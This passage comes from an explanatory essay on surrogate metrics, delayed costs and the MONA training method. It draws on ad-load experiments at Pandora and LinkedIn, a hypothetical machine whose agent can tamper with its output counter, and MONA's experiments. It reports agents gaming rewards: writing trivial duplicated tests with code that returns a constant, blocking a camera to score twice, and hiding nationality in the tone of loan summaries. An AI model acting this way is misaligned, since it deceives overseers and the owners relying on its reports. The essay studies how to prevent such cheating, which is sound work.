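Listening time per active day, a plausible surrogate, would have missed most of the harm in this experiment. Only 18% of the lost listening came from shorter listening on active days, and the rest came from people listening on fewer days or leaving altogether. More ads also had another late effect, which was that more people bought the ad-free subscription. Goli and colleagues had agreed not to discuss what the results meant for company policy, so they do not report whether Pandora changed its objective.

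Later experiments had mixed results. Yan and colleagues varied the number of ads in LinkedIn's feed for about three months and found that the long-term effects on clicks and revenue were much smaller than the immediate ones. But most of the long-term effects had not levelled off, so the final effects may be larger. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a second Pandora experiment, which covered more than seven million users for 18 months. Listening again took over a year to settle, but subscriptions took less than six months, so even one company may need different waiting periods for different outcomes. On Facebook, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) hid 82% of ads from some users, and their time on the site rose by only 6%.

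### When rewarding a signal spoils it

The main objection to surrogates is that a measure may predict well under the old policy and stop predicting once the agent has a reason to change it. The forecast from old records is an average over the actions that used to produce each reading:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[Y \mid s] = \sum_a P_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid s,a].$$

If the validity condition holds, the last term is the same for every action, so the mix of actions makes no difference. Otherwise, a new policy can change the mix and make the forecast wrong. Suppose that, of the past runs that left the machine's gauge unchanged, 99% were gentle and 1% were hard runs with oiled bearings. An unchanged gauge then predicts an average bill of 0.04. If the agent starts oiling the bearings and running the machine hard every time, the average bill for the same reading rises to 4.

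The link between early and late outcomes can also change for reasons outside the agent's control. Maystre and colleagues point out that a first recommendation may be valuable only if later ones bring the show back to the listener's attention. If another team changes the later recommendations so that they no longer do this, the same first listen will lead to fewer return days. Their banner forecasts stayed accurate under the new ranking, but that test covered only one recommendation per user, and years of optimising for the same signal would test the forecasts more severely.

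### Re-estimation with long-run control groups

The usual remedy is to keep checking the forecast against late outcomes. A company leaves a random group of users on the old policy, waits for the outcomes in both groups, and compares the actual difference with the predicted one. It then refits the forecast to recent records. Spotify refits its models regularly. According to Collis in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Facebook runs thousands of tests a day and keeps a group that sees none of the changes, which lets it measure their combined long-term effect.

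A control group can reveal that a surrogate has failed, but refitting the same surrogate may not fix it. Once the machine's records include bills for oiled hard runs, the refitted surrogate predicts a larger bill from an unchanged gauge reading. But it deducts the same amount from the agent's reward for a gentle run as for an oiled hard one, so the hard run still earns 2 more. The designer needs another early measure, such as readings from a vibration sensor on the gearbox.

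Practitioners interviewed for *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) mostly checked whether short-run and long-run results led to the same decision, for example by having the same sign. Pandora's one-month estimate of the effect on listening would have passed that test, even though it was a third of the final size. Agreement on the sign may be enough to choose between two versions of a product, but an agent that has to weigh output against wear also needs the size of the cost.

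Randomising individual users also misses effects on anyone outside the two groups. Hohnhold and colleagues note that their experiments could not capture how advertisers would respond. Gwern, concerned that readers put off by ads would share fewer links, turned ads on or off for all visitors to a personal website in random two-day blocks. Gwern estimated that total traffic would fall by 14% if all visitors saw ads. This result comes from one site, and two-day blocks are too short to detect habits that take months to form.

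Control groups cannot remove the delay. If bills take 300 steps to arrive, an oiled machine has already lost 600 by the time the first unexpected bill arrives.

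## Whether the agent or its overseer should look ahead

An overseer who rates behaviour before its consequences appear, or who rewards an early signal of them, has to know something about what those consequences will be. Training an agent over a long horizon can work without that knowledge, because if repair bills are subtracted from the agent's recorded reward, it can learn that running equipment hard causes them even when nobody at the company has noticed the link.

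The same training also teaches an agent to exploit flaws in the reward. Suppose the agent can give up 1 in reward now to adjust the machine's output counter so that it overcounts by 1 on every later step. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the adjustment is worth $-1 + 99 = 98$ to the agent, while the owners lose 1. An agent that counted only the current step would leave the counter alone, because tampering would lose it 1. But it would also treat a hard run as a gain of 2, because the cost comes later, so the overseer would have to look ahead instead. The choice of horizon therefore depends on whether the overseer is more likely to miss a flaw in the reward or a late cost.

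### How MONA divides the work

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose giving all the foresight to the overseer. The name of their method, developed at Google DeepMind, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent picks the action that maximises

$$r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Nothing that happens after the current step enters the objective, so the agent in effect trains with a discount factor of zero. In practice, the learner cuts each recorded episode into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward and then trains as usual.

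For the machine, let $q$ be the share of the repair bill that the overseer foresees and charges at the time of the run. A hard run is then worth

$$2 - 5q$$

to the agent, whatever the delay. With full foresight this is −3, and the agent runs the machine gently. If the overseer has never heard of the bills, it is +2, and it stays at +2 after they start to arrive. Each bill lowers the reward on its own step by 5 whatever the agent does on that step, so the agent learns nothing from it.

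The overseer does not have to know the best way to do the task. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value an expert would get by taking over after the current step, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, measured by the recorded reward. Suppose the expert knows about the bills and always runs the machine gently. When a rush order raises the gain from a hard run to 6, the approval is −5 and the total is +1, so the agent takes a hard run that the expert would have refused.

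The main theorem about MONA concerns what the agent has an incentive to control. In a causal diagram, an agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path leads from its action, through that variable, to something that counts towards its objective. Under ordinary training, paths run from each action through all the later states to all the later rewards. Under MONA, they stop at the current state, the current reward and the current approval. The agent therefore has no incentive to raise the counter's future readings, but it still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its action.

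The theorem describes incentives, but an agent may do harm without an incentive to do so. It could adjust the counter as a side effect of doing something the overseer likes. A language model may also have aims from earlier training.

### The coding experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a task in which a language model writes tests for its own code. The model first writes ten tests for a short Python problem, each giving an input and the correct output. It then writes code to solve the problem, and its reward is the share of these tests that the code passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code. A second language model scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct, but its instructions do not mention how much of the problem the tests should cover. A full score from the second model is worth a tenth as much as passing all the tests.

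The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model of the time. It was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained ten copies with each method. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the reward the code later earned.

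After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating consistently. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Later in training, it wrote code that returned a constant. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. The ordinary agent finished with the higher recorded reward, but the MONA agent did better on high-quality tests that neither had seen.

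Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, asked Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, why the MONA agent did not write trivial tests too. A trivial test can be correct, so a rater who checked only correctness would give it full marks. Lindner replied that the rating model probably also favoured more thorough tests, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA removed the incentive to write easy tests, but the agent seems to have written good ones because of the rater and the model's existing tendencies.

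The agents sometimes also cheated within a single step, by writing code that listed each test input with its expected output. The penalty for long code, not MONA, limited this.

The experiment shows that a short horizon can remove a two-step exploit that the overseer has not detected. It is only partial evidence on late costs, because it does not include a loss that the overseer failed to foresee but a long-horizon agent would have learned to avoid.

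### How accurate the foresight has to be

Farquhar and colleagues used a small grid world in which an agent can score twice by blocking a camera. They took the approval from a policy that scored once, as intended, and added random noise to vary the approval's quality. They also varied the number of steps the agent optimised over, from one to all 50.

The one-step agent behaved as intended when approval was accurate. When approval was noisy, the agent had to look further ahead by itself to complete the task, but if it looked too far it learned to block the camera. Some horizons in between worked well even with a lot of noise. Lindner told Filan that the workable range was something like 5 to 15 steps, and that noise had done less damage than he expected.

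Lindner also called random noise a fairly benign kind of error and left open what systematic bias would do. An overseer who doesn't know about a late cost is systematically biased. If the overseer's penalty for a hard run varies randomly around 5, the agent still learns that a hard run is worth −3 on average. But an agent whose overseer always misses two thirds of the cost will run the machine hard, and more ratings of the same kind will not change that.

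An intermediate horizon can make up for a poor overseer only if the late cost arrives before the exploit yields reward. The adjusted counter shows a profit within three steps, but the bill takes ten to arrive, so any horizon long enough to include the bill also rewards the tampering. If the exploit took 30 steps to yield reward, a horizon of 15 would include the bill but not the gain from tampering. Late costs are slow by definition, so they are less likely to arrive first.

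Lengthening the horizon a little at a time is no more reliable than raising $\gamma$ gradually, and for the same reason. In an example from the paper, an agent takes the better of two paths if it counts one step or all three, but the worse path if it counts two.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the same grid world to test approval that comes from a trained model. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues released, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and the MONA agent in none. Heath then built approval from two simple classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict cheating. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the original approval.

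These trials were small. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. The result does not establish that learned approval is safe because, as Heath acknowledges, an agent that seldom completes anything has little opportunity to cheat. Heath did not replicate the coding experiment.

### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues expect a MONA agent to earn less recorded reward than an ordinary one, almost by definition. They give the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players at first took the move for a blunder and later judged it brilliant. An overseer who did not understand it would not have approved it. Filan thinks this overstates the loss, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggests training a Go program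 on the approval of a good amateur to see how far it surpasses that player. Lindner is generally hopeful because people can often recognise a good plan they could not have produced.

This hope only partly applies to late costs. A good plan can come with an explanation that helps the overseer recognise it, but an agent trained on one step at a time has no reason to discover a late cost, such as a repair bill, and so can't explain it to the overseer.

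MONA also does not protect against a single bad step that the overseer rates well. The paper's example is a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear. Lindner thinks training on ratings of single replies is already close to MONA, so the method would not have prevented a failure like the GPT-4o update. Running the machine hard is also this kind of failure, because a single action does the damage immediately and the overseer does not know what it will cost.

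The usual defence of leaving foresight to the overseer is that single steps are easier to check than long plans and can do less harm. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to keep each step too small to do unacceptable damage. Designers can apply that rule when damage shows at once, but when it takes months to appear, a step may look small only because nobody has seen its full effect.

A reader of *MONA*, a blog post about the method by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, raised a similar worry, asking whether the agent would learn actions that impress the judges but achieve nothing. The reply gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. If the overseer approves a click on the wrong link, the mistake is visible on the next page and the overseer can approve going back. The reply also recommended letting the overseer see the state immediately after each action. For the machine, this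 would help if the state included a wear gauge, but not if the first sign of damage were the bill.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for later systems whose plans people cannot reliably judge. They did not recommend using it then, when developers could still mostly detect and correct cheating by AI systems.

### When approval depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues rule out letting the overseer see an action's outcome before approving it. Doing so might catch unforeseen costs, but it can also bring multi-step cheating back. They tested a mild version in a task where an agent was supposed to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality. A frozen model, which was not being trained, made a decision from each summary. The reward for that decision, which favoured one nationality by design, served as the approval. The agent learned to convey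 nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model decided accordingly.

The paper ranks ways of building approval from safest to riskiest. The table applies a shortened version of that ranking to a bill the overseer does not foresee and a faulty counter the overseer does not know about.

| How the overseer sets approval | Charges for the bill? | Rewards tampering with the counter? |
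|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the step would help the overseer finish the task | no | no |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on | no | no |
| Relies on a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | if the forecaster expects the bill | if the forecaster expects the higher count |
| Simulates the rest of the task and uses the resulting reward | if the simulator includes the bill | if the simulator includes the fault |
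| Waits for the real outcome | yes | yes |

The two answers change together because the last three methods pass on a forecast or record of the reward without the reasons for it. If a counter has been adjusted to show high output, a market can correctly predict the high reading, but its prediction doesn't show the overseer that the reading is false.

According to Filan, approval goes wrong when the overseer foresees that an action will raise the count but not that it will do so through tampering. An overseer who does not foresee the higher count has no reason to approve the action, and one who foresees both the higher count and the tampering will refuse. Lindner considers such partial foresight unlikely when a person imagines the future step by step, but accepts that it could happen with a prediction market. Filan's other example is an agent that sets up a company or a program to pursue a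 target. The overseer can be confident that it will reach the target without being able to tell how.

### Can approval and hindsight be combined?

The ban on observed outcomes conflicts with the hindsight training of Liang and colleagues, whose raters did much better after seeing a simulated outcome. In response, Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight can address flattery, which takes a single step, but warn that it can encourage cheating over several steps. For very capable future systems, they consider it safer to rely on foresight and improve the overseer's judgement by other means, such as giving raters AI assistance.

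Because the simulator never sees the conversation, the assistant cannot distort the simulator's forecast of what happens after a given purchase. But the assistant still influences which purchase the customer makes, as good advice should. In the loan test, the agent's text also influenced someone else's decision, and the result of that decision became the agent's score. However, the loan reward was biased on purpose, while the shopping simulator reported whether a product had the required feature.

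Simulated outcomes are therefore only as safe as people's judgement of them. A rater who sees a simulated repair invoice will give the hard run a lower rating. If raters see only a high output count, they will rate the tampering highly, but they will object if they also see the agent adjusting the counter. Lindner makes the related point that a person who watches a simulation of being misled may be more sceptical than one who gives a rating after actually being misled.

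This suggests a way to combine the methods. The agent would train on one step at a time, as in MONA. Before approving an action, the overseer would see a simulation of its physical consequences, including wear and repairs, but not the agent's future reward. Engineers could build the simulator from the records of other machines, which the agent cannot alter. A hard run would then immediately lower the agent's reward by 5, and adjusting the counter would still only lower it by 1. Farquhar and colleagues also note that an imperfect simulator gives an agent no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out.

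The combination would still miss costs that nobody has recorded. A long-horizon agent keeps its advantage on those costs, provided they affect its reward. The combination would also depend on the overseer studying the simulated events closely enough to notice when a good result was achieved by bad means.

Neither team tested such a combination, and their tasks could not have tested it fully. The coding task had a two-step exploit but no delayed harm. The shopping task had a delayed outcome but gave the assistant no later steps to prepare for. A proper test would need a task with both multiple steps and delayed harm, and an overseer who doesn't know about the exploit or the harm at the start.
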